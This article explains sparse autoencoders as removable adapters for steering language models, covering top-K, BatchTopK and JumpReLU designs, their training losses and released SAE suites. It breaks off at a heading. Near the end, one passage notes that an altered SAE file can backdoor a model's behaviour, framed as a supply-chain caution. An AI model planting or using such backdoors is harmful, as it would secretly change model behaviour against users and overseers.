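# Sparse autoencoders as adapters that change a language model's behaviour

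## Language model activations, sparse autoencoders and adapters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts a language model's internal state into a short list of active "features" and then reconstructs an approximation of that state from the list. Researchers first trained SAEs on language models to interpret them, since many features respond to something a person can name, such as computer code or flattery. Someone can also insert an SAE into a running model and change one value in the list, which changes the state from which the model computes its next word. Used this way, the SAE works much like an adapter, a removable set of weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed.

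### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and $d$ = 2,304, so a 100-token prompt produces 100 activations of 2,304 numbers each at every layer.

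The blocks don't overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this running sum, the residual stream, as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP block, and $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it picks the next token from those scores. The addition makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. A vector that someone adds after layer 12 becomes part of what layers 13 to 26 read, and no weight has changed.

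### Neurons, directions and superposition

Inside an MLP block, the model expands the $d$ numbers into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and projects the result back down to $d$ numbers. Each entry of the longer vector is called a neuron. Many neurons don't seem to stand for a single concept, which makes them harder to read and edit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Increasing its activation to get more Korean text would presumably produce some HTTP requests too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier article on the same site, had already reported that cleanly interpretable neurons seem rare in large language models.

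The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) summarises as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. How strongly a concept is present then depends on how far the activation extends along its direction, which need not line up with any one neuron. Superposition is the further claim that a network has more of these directions than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

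Nearly is good enough only under a condition, which a line of algebra brings out. Suppose an activation is a sum of concepts, $x = \sum_i f_i v_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, a vector of length one. To measure concept $j$, take the dot product of $x$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot x = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts, and superposition depends on sparsity to keep it small. If only a few dozen concepts are present on a given token, the sum has few terms, each small, and a threshold can remove it. If thousands were present, the small terms could add up to more than $f_j$.

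Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where features are sparse and uncorrelated. In real text, concepts often occur together (a passage about Paris is often also about France), and interference between them may not behave like small random noise.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputed the premise, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or the negative side of a neuron) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. Two better-controlled studies followed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable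 Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token through a few "expert" MLPs, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora and colleagues had tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and found that only about 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely, which made neurons as compact a basis as SAE features.

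There are reasons for caution. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the zeroing test on 23 open models and found that, on each token, larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepts that people may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*).

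This dispute matters less for editing a model than for interpreting it. A direction is useful for editing if adding it to the residual stream has a predictable effect, whether or not superposition is the reason an SAE was needed to find it. But if neurons turn out to be interpretable, people can edit them directly, and an SAE is only worth using if it makes possible something that editing neurons doesn't.

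### The ReLU autoencoder and its loss

An SAE tries to recover the list of concept strengths from the activation alone. The early form for language models, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

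Here $x$ is the activation, with $d$ entries, and $n$ is the number of features, which the researcher usually sets to several times $d$. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is an offset that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ holds one bias per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $z$ is the sparse code, which has $n$ values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, turns the code into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

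Training needs a large stock of activations from the frozen model and no labels. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values in the code. The constant $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

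In a small example with $d$ = 2, $n$ = 3 and no offset, the decoder columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), the encoder rows are the same three vectors, and every encoder bias is −0.5. For the activation (3, 0.2), the encoder computes 2.5, −0.3 and −2.46, and ReLU leaves the code (2.5, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), which loses the small second component and reduces the first from 3 to 2.5. The error is (0.5, 0.2), with squared length 0.29, and at $\lambda$ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.25.

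More training on this activation would raise the 2.5, but never to 3. If a single feature is active with true strength $a$, the loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, which is 2.95 in the example. The L1 penalty therefore biases active values downwards. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to replace the penalty with the top-K activation, which keeps the K largest values on each token and zeroes the rest.

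Researchers want to limit the number of nonzero entries in the code, written L0. They penalise L1 instead because L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. In the toy case, L0 is 1. For real SAEs, researchers report the average L0 over many tokens. The SAEs that Ferrao and colleagues used for the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B Gemma-2 models average 73 and 130 active features per token.

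Multiplying out the decoder gives the formula on which feature editing rests:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) describes $w_i$ as the residual-stream direction of feature $i$, with $z_i$ as the amount that the feature contributes. This is the feature's decoder direction. The encoder has its own vector for the same feature, and the two can differ. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) distinguishes them as detection and representation directions. For editing, the decoder direction is the one that counts: raising $z_i$ by 5 moves the reconstruction by exactly $5w_i$. A "feature", then, is one entry of the code together with its decoder direction. Many papers say "latent" for the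 same thing.

SAEs were first applied to language models in 2023, by Bricken and colleagues and, separately, by Cunningham and colleagues. Both groups used a ReLU, an L1 penalty and a linear decoder, which *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists as the early design. Bricken's group split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A year later, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Anthropic still used SAE features in its 2026 safety evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, though it had some complaints about them. An ordinary SAE reads one token position at a time, so even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, according to a Transformer Circuits Thread post about averaging activations over a whole conversational turn. Many of those activations concern syntax or the choice of a particular token.

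### Adapters, and the sense in which an SAE is one

Adapters come from a different problem. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so someone who wants ten specialised versions of a model has to store ten models. The alternative is to freeze the original and train a small number of additional weights. Hu and colleagues introduced what is now the standard method in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, the output becomes

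$$y = W_0 x + BAx$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $k$ or $d$. $A$ squeezes the input into $r$ numbers and $B$ spreads them out again. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. In the usual set-up, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it, $B$ starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training gives it one. Afterwards an engineer can add the product $BA$ into $W_0$, and the model runs as fast as before.

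IA3, a method from 2022, trains even fewer parameters than LoRA. It trains vectors instead of matrices, and multiplies them entry by entry with the neuron activations in each MLP block and with the "keys" and "values" that each attention block uses to compute its output. This can turn those quantities up or down but can't add anything new. Multiplying an SAE's code by a trained vector in the same way would turn features up or down.

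An SAE attaches to a model in the way an adapter does. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes experiments with pretrained SAEs inserted in the middle layers of Gemma-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, which have 2 to 70 billion weights, all left unchanged. Later layers receive $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$. Switching the SAE off restores the original model exactly. While it is on, changing the code $z$ or the SAE's weights changes what the later layers receive, and so can change the model's behaviour. Ferrao and colleagues freeze both the model and the SAE, and train a third module that outputs changes to the features. They call their system a "Feature Adapter".

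Engineers train a LoRA to change a model's behaviour, but they train an SAE to reproduce the activation it receives, which it never does perfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation in GPT-4 with the unedited output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure that uses setting the activation to zero as its baseline, but that score reflects the damage done by zeroing more than the quality of the SAE. Replacing the activation with the SAE's output is therefore an intervention even when nobody edits a feature. Engineers also can't merge an SAE into the model's weights, as they can a LoRA, because the ReLU between its encoder and decoder makes it nonlinear. The SAE therefore adds computation on every token while it is on.

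### Counting the weights

An SAE's encoder and decoder matrices have $dn$ weights each, so the SAE has about $2dn$ weights, plus a much smaller number of biases and offsets ($n + d$). For Gemma-2-2B with $n$ = 16,384, this is 2 × 2,304 × 16,384, or about 75 million weights, which is 3% of the model's roughly 2.6 billion. A LoRA of rank $r$ = 16 on a single $d$-by-$d$ matrix has 2 × 2,304 × 16 weights, or about 74,000. The SAE is 1,024 times larger, and this ratio is $n/r$ regardless of the model's width. The SAE is also about fourteen times larger than the $d$-by-$d$ matrix that the LoRA modifies.

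That comparison somewhat understates LoRA's usual size, since people rarely adapt just one matrix. Rank 16 on all the attention and MLP matrices in all 26 layers comes to about 21 million weights, which is still less than a third of the 75 million in one SAE at one layer. An SAE is therefore large compared with the adapters people ordinarily train, though small compared with the model. But an SAE needs to be trained only once, and any number of edits can share it. Ferrao's group downloaded theirs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. A researcher can share an edit of one feature with a colleague who already has the SAE by sending only the feature's index and its new value.

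## How a top-K sparse autoencoder is built and trained

The ReLU autoencoder controls sparsity indirectly. A researcher chooses the penalty strength $\lambda$, trains the SAE, and only then learns how many features are active on an average token. If the number is wrong, the researcher has to change $\lambda$ and train again. With a top-K SAE, the researcher sets the number of active features, K, directly. On every token, the encoder keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero.

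*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the method for images, mainly handwritten digits and pictures of toys. The encoder was the transpose of the decoder, and the only nonlinearity was selecting the K largest values. Gao and colleagues adapted the method to GPT-2 small and GPT-4, and did not require the encoder to remain the transpose of the decoder during training.

### The encoder and the loss

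In the language-model version, the encoder, decoder and loss are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The symbols have the same meanings as in the ReLU autoencoder, but there is no L1 penalty or encoder bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. Gao and colleagues found that removing the bias made no difference to the final error, although training converged slightly more slowly. They point out that this encoder is equivalent to applying a threshold that varies by token so that exactly K values exceed it. Most later variants differ from top-K mainly in where they set the threshold.

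Gao's group also rescaled the decoder columns to length one after every training step. ReLU SAEs need a constraint like this because training could otherwise reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to match, without making the activations any sparser. A top-K SAE has no L1 penalty, so the rescaling is optional, but it still lowered the error slightly.

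Choosing features with one matrix multiplication is a shortcut. Finding the K directions that together reconstruct $x$ best is too slow to do for every token. Makhzani and Frey proved that the shortcut finds the right features under a certain condition. Suppose $x$ is exactly a sum of K decoder directions of length one, with strengths $z_1 \geq \dots \geq z_K > 0$, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute dot product between any two directions in the whole dictionary. Encoding with the transposed decoder then picks the right K features if

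$$K\mu \leq \frac{z_K}{2 z_1}$$

SAEs for language models are far from meeting the condition for this guarantee. The right-hand side is at most 1/2. A set of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size used earlier for Gemma-2-2B, has a $\mu$ of at least about 0.019 (a limit called the Welch bound), so the condition fails for every K above 25. In practice, the shortcut depends on the interference between features partly cancelling out. It works well enough to train useful SAEs, but it isn't guaranteed to pick the best K features.

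### An example with six features

The example SAE has $d$ = 4, six features, K = 3 and no offset, and its encoder rows equal its decoder columns. The activation is (3, 0.5, 1, 2). For comparison, the last column of the table shows a ReLU encoder with the same directions and a bias of −0.5 on every feature.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder output | Top-K code | ReLU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
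| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | −2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The top-K encoder keeps features 1, 3 and 4 at full value. The reconstruction is (3, 0, 1, 2), the error is (0, 0.5, 0, 0), and the loss is 0.25.

Training on this activation changes only the features that the top-K step kept. The gradient of the loss with respect to decoder column $i$ is $-2z_i(x - \hat{x})$, which is zero whenever $z_i$ is zero, and the encoder row of a discarded feature gets no gradient either. Feature 2 therefore gets no update, even though it points exactly along the component missing from the reconstruction. The decoder columns of features 1, 3 and 4 each tilt slightly towards the second coordinate instead.

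The zeros also save computation. With 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B, the encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per token, because it has to compute every value before it can rank them. The decoder uses only the columns of the active features, so at K = 64 it needs about 147,000. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip the zeros in the decoder and in most of the gradient calculations, which in theory reduces the computation for training by up to a factor of six.

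### Shrinkage, and a test for it

The ReLU column shows the effect of an L1 penalty on the same activation. The smallest $\lambda$ that switches feature 2 off is 1, which subtracts $\lambda/2$ = 0.5 from every active value and halves feature 3. The ReLU SAE keeps the same three active features as the top-K SAE, but its squared error is 1.0 instead of 0.25.

To find out whether real SAEs shrink values in this way, Gao and colleagues ran the encoder, recorded which features were active on each token, and froze both that record and the decoder. They then adjusted only the active values, keeping them positive, to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. If an encoder has no systematic bias, the adjustments should go up about as often as down. For ReLU SAEs they went up on average. For top-K SAEs they were smaller and showed no such bias. (In the toy example, the test would raise the ReLU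 values back to 3, 1 and 2, and would leave the top-K code alone.)

The adjustment improved both kinds of SAE but closed only part of the gap between them, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain the ReLU SAEs' disadvantage. The adjustment can't change which features are active or their directions, so the rest of the gap must come from one or both of those.

Dropping the penalty also removes the need to tune its strength. For their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, Gao's group tried five penalty strengths and four learning rates. They couldn't train a ReLU SAE to an exact L0, so they interpolated between trained SAEs to compare the methods at 128 active features. At equal sparsity, the top-K SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than the ReLU ones and degraded the model's predictions less when their output replaced the activations. Their advantage in reconstruction grew with the number of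 features.

The top-K features also had fewer stray weak activations. The group automatically generated a short text pattern for each feature, then tested how well the pattern predicted where the feature was active. Patterns for top-K features correctly identified over 1.5 times as large a share of true activations as patterns for ReLU features, with only slightly more false positives. The test used GPT-2 small and patterns too simple to describe abstract features.

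### Dead features

A feature gets no gradient on tokens where it falls outside the top K. If its encoder output is too low to reach the top K on any token, training never raises it, and the feature takes up memory without contributing to a reconstruction. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead when it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens.

Makhzani and Frey had already encountered this problem when training on handwritten digits with K = 15. In the first few passes through the data, individual hidden units came to respond to particular groups of training images, and the remaining units stopped learning. They solved this by starting at K = 100, which gave every unit a reasonable chance of being selected, and lowering K steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

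Dead features become more common as SAEs grow, and ReLU SAEs have them too. Anthropic trained a ReLU SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were live. Gao's group found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no precautions. They used two remedies, and most of the improvement came from combining them.

One remedy is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature starts out adding the same direction it detects. The paper says little about why this helps. A plausible reason is that a feature with unrelated encoder and decoder directions mostly adds noise when active, so training pushes its output down before it learns anything useful.

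The other is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead features a task of their own. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error that the live features leave behind. The SAE takes the dead features with the largest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them, and uses only these to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error. Training then minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

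with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. The second term sends a gradient to features that the first term can't reach, and pulls them towards whatever the live features are failing to reconstruct. Once one of them is useful enough to enter the top K, it trains normally. The encoder has already computed all the values this needs, so the auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

With both remedies, 7% of the features in the 16-million-feature GPT-4 SAE were dead. That is still more than a million features.

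### How the error depends on the number of features and on K

A researcher training a top-K SAE has two main numbers to choose: $n$, the number of features, and K. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations until they converged, and fitted one formula to the results:

$$L(n,K) = e^{\,-0.50 + 0.26 \ln K - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln K \ln n} + e^{\,-1.32 - 0.085 \ln K}$$

The normalised error $L$ is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. An $L$ of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an $L$ of 1 means it is no better than predicting the average.

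For $n$ = 131,072, where $\ln n$ = 11.78, the formula gives:

| K | First term | Second term | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 |

More features can reduce only the first term. Doubling $n$ cuts that term by about 11% at K = 32 and about 14% at K = 128, so extra features help more when more of them can be active at once. The second term makes up nearly half of the error at K = 32. Gao's group hadn't expected error that more features can't remove, and suggests that GPT-4's activations may contain unstructured noise or some structure that sparse features don't capture.

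Raising K is a much more efficient way to lower the error than adding features. Taken at face value, the formula implies that an SAE with K = 32 would need about nineteen times as many features as one with K = 128 to reach the same error. Adding features also requires more training. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so doubling the features takes about 57% more tokens and roughly triples the total computation. SAEs for larger language models need more features to reach the same error at a given K.

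A large K is not necessarily the right choice. The formula holds only while K is far below $d$. As K approaches $d$, reconstruction becomes easy and the code stops being sparse. On GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, features from SAEs with a higher K were harder to describe with simple text patterns. Their match to known concepts such as sentiment improved at first as K rose, but had worsened again by K = 512. With K = 1 and unlimited features, an SAE could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, but those features would explain nothing.

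### One budget for every token

Top-K is simple, but it gives every token the same number of features, whether or not that many are useful. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and say they would rather fix the average number of active features than the number on each token.

Suppose the six-feature SAE, which keeps three activations per token, encodes two tokens with nonzero activations (4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and (2.2, 2, 2.1, 1.9). On the first token, one feature is much stronger than the rest, and the other two activations that top-K keeps are only 0.3 and 0.2. On the second, four features are about equally strong, and top-K has to drop one. The squared errors are 0.01 and 3.61, so almost all of the loss comes from the second token, which needs more than three features.

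An SAE can also perform worse if K is changed after training. Gao's group ran trained SAEs with different values of K. Raising K slightly above its training value still reduced the error. Similarly, Makhzani and Frey got slightly better image classification by keeping a few more units at test time than in training. Raising K well above its training value made the error substantially worse, although the effect on the language model's predictions was milder. Gao's group describe this as a sort of overfitting to K. Features ranked below the top K on a token don't affect the training loss there, so training doesn't make their values accurate.

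Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds up the loss at two values of K:

$$\mathcal{L}(K) + \tfrac{1}{8}\mathcal{L}(4K)$$

Training can also add a second reconstruction error to the loss. For an SAE with K = 32, this term measures the error when reconstructing from the 128 largest values, and it has an eighth of the weight of the main term. Adding it kept the error from rising at any run-time K, but made the error at the training K slightly higher. It also allowed a fixed threshold to replace the top-K rule after training without losing accuracy, so that the number of active features could vary between tokens. With ordinary top-K training, the fixed threshold matched top-K only at sparsity levels below the training K.

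### Sharing the budget across a batch

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, dealt with the fixed budget more directly. During training, they keep the $B \times K$ largest encoder outputs across a batch of $B$ tokens and set the rest to zero. Each token still gets $K$ features on average, but can get more or fewer. For the two toy activations, the six largest values are 4, 2.2, 2.1, 2, 1.9 and 0.3, so the first token gets two features and the second gets four. The total squared error falls from 3.62 to 0.05.

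In BatchTopK training, a token's code depends on which other tokens are in the batch, which would make an SAE useless as a stable part of a model. So after training, a BatchTopK SAE switches to a single fixed threshold, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also explains. Bussmann's group set this threshold by taking the smallest value that survives in each batch and averaging it over many batches. The SAE then keeps encoder outputs above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

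Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B with K set to 16, 32 and 64. It reconstructed activations more accurately than top-K in every test. The number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The tokens with the fewest were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries hardly any information. They didn't measure whether the features were as easy to interpret as top-K's, and only argue that they should be because the two designs are so similar.

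A 2026 method lets a prediction about the text set the budget. Yao, Zhang and Du (2026), in *AdaptiveK*, had GPT-4.1-mini score passages from 0 to 10 for complexity, on criteria such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to predict the score $c$ from the activation. The SAE runs the probe first and sets its K from the result:

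$$K = K_{\min} + \frac{K_{\max} - K_{\min}}{1 + \exp\left(-s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - 0.5\right)\right)}$$

The constant $s$ controls how sharply K rises around the middle of the scale. In an illustration with six passages on the small model Pythia-160M, K went from about 90 for one of the simplest to 294 for one of the most complex. (The same illustration has a top-K SAE with K = 640, which used only 461 features on one passage. The encoder had run out of positive values, so "exactly K" is really "at most K" once K is very large.)

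Yao and colleagues report better reconstructions than SAEs with fixed sparsity across ten language models, and their method needs one training run instead of one for each K. Their probe predicts GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of how complex a passage reads, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.85 on the models they plot. But these ratings are an indirect guide to how many features an activation needs. BatchTopK uses the encoder outputs to vary the number of features per activation, without labels or a probe.

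*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) keeps K fixed and adds either of two training penalties that make the encoder outputs sparser before the top-K step. The paper uses image models, so it is an open question whether the approach carries over to language models.

### JumpReLU, the main rival

JumpReLU SAEs drop the budget altogether and learn a separate threshold for each feature. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define the encoder's output for feature $i$ as

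$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the value before thresholding and $\theta_i$ is the learned threshold. They train the SAE on the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active features, so the penalty is on L0 itself.

Penalising L0 avoids shrinkage because each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, whatever its value. If a feature doesn't overlap with any other, setting its value $a$ to zero adds $a^2$ to the squared error and removes $\lambda$ from the penalty, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. In the six-feature example, any $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 1 removes feature 2 and leaves the values 3, 1 and 2 unchanged, just as top-K does.

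The difficulty is in training the thresholds. For any one token, moving $\theta_i$ by a tiny amount almost never changes which features are active, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many tokens, though, a slightly higher threshold does drop a few more values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gradient of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\right] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

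Here $I_i = 2\theta_i\, w_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ measures how much the reconstruction error increases when a value of feature $i$ right at its threshold is set to zero, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often such values occur. Training lowers the threshold if this increase is greater than $\lambda$ and raises it if the increase is smaller. The method estimates the gradient using only tokens where the feature's value falls within a narrow window around the threshold.

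On Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features, JumpReLU SAEs matched top-K SAEs or did slightly better at each level of sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs also train faster because they don't rank the encoder outputs. Five people who rated 405 features found the two kinds about equally interpretable. Both kinds had a few features, less than 0.06% of the total, that were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be hard to interpret.

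JumpReLU brings back the tuning that top-K had removed, since $\lambda$ sets L0 only indirectly. Bussmann and colleagues count this as a major drawback. *Jumping Ahead* does offer a way round it, which is to replace the penalty with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^{\mathrm{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

so that training pushes the number of active features towards a chosen target.

| SAE | Where the threshold comes from | Active features per token |
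|---|---|---|
| Top-K | The token's own K largest values | K |
| BatchTopK | The whole batch in training, then one fixed value | Varies, K on average |
| AdaptiveK | As top-K, with K set by a probe | Varies with predicted complexity |
| JumpReLU | Learned separately for each feature | Varies |

None of these rules is clearly the best. Bussmann's group found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions except at K = 16. Each group found that its own method did at least as well as most competitors, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues call their own method, JumpReLU, only a mild improvement. For someone choosing between released SAEs, the model, layer and L0 they cover probably matter more than which of these rules they use.

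### What the released suites use

Most people who edit features download an SAE instead of training one, so whoever trained it has often made this choice for them. The two big model-specific suites of 2025 and 2026 differ in this choice.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The SAEs come in three sparsity levels, with target averages of roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active features per token (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026).

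They also use a Matryoshka loss, named after the nested Russian dolls. It requires the first few features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. The early features therefore have to stay general. Without this loss, a wide SAE tends to suffer from absorption, where a general feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" may not be active on "snake" because there is a separate snake feature. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the improvements from Matryoshka training concern first-letter features like this one, and Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs in board-game experiments where researchers knew the true features. This evidence is narrower than the claim on Google DeepMind's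 *Gemma Scope* page, which presents Matryoshka training as a way to find more useful concepts.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses plain top-K, with K = 50 or K = 100. It covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 544 SAEs in 14 groups. Most have 16 times as many features as the activation has entries. The recipe closely follows Gao's, including the auxiliary loss and its weight of 1/32, and the team reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all the SAEs. The team also excluded activations with extreme norms, which came mostly from the first token of a text and made training unstable.

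JumpReLU is also more common than top-K in the open collections of transcoders that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. *Qwen-Scope* is therefore a natural choice for studying top-K on recent models. For its five dense models, it has SAEs with K = 50 and K = 100 at the same width, so a researcher can change K and hold everything else fixed. For its two models with "expert" MLPs, the K = 100 SAEs have four times as many features as the K = 50 ones, so comparing them can't separate the effect of K from the effect of width.

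## Inserting the autoencoder and editing its features

Once an SAE is running inside a language model, a user can change the feature values that pass from its encoder to its decoder. The effect on the model depends on how the program handles the reconstruction error and, in a top-K SAE, on whether the edit comes before or after the SAE selects the K largest values.

### The forward pass, step by step

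Suppose the SAE reads the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Layers 1 to 12 run as usual. For each token, the program that runs the model then does the following:

1. It reads the activation $x$ and normalises it in the same way as during the SAE's training.
2. It encodes $x$ as the sparse code $z$. In a top-K SAE, this step includes the top-K selection.
3. It edits the code, replacing $z$ with $z'$.
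4. It decodes $z'$ into a vector of the original length and undoes the normalisation.
5. It passes the result to layer 13 in place of $x$.

Normalisation sets the units of a feature value. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiplied every activation by the same constant, so a feature value of 5 means the same amount of change on every token. Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each activation's entries and rescaled the activation to length one. With their SAEs, a value of 5 makes a bigger change on tokens with longer activations, because step 4 multiplies the length back in.

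The user also has to decide which tokens to edit. A changed activation feeds directly into later layers at the same token and affects later tokens through attention. Some interventions edit every token, including each new one the model generates. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for making models follow instructions, instead edits the activation of the last input token.

Everything from layer 13 onwards depends on the SAE's output. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that an altered SAE file can itself change a model's behaviour, so users have to trust the file's source as they would the source of any other weights.

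### Four edits

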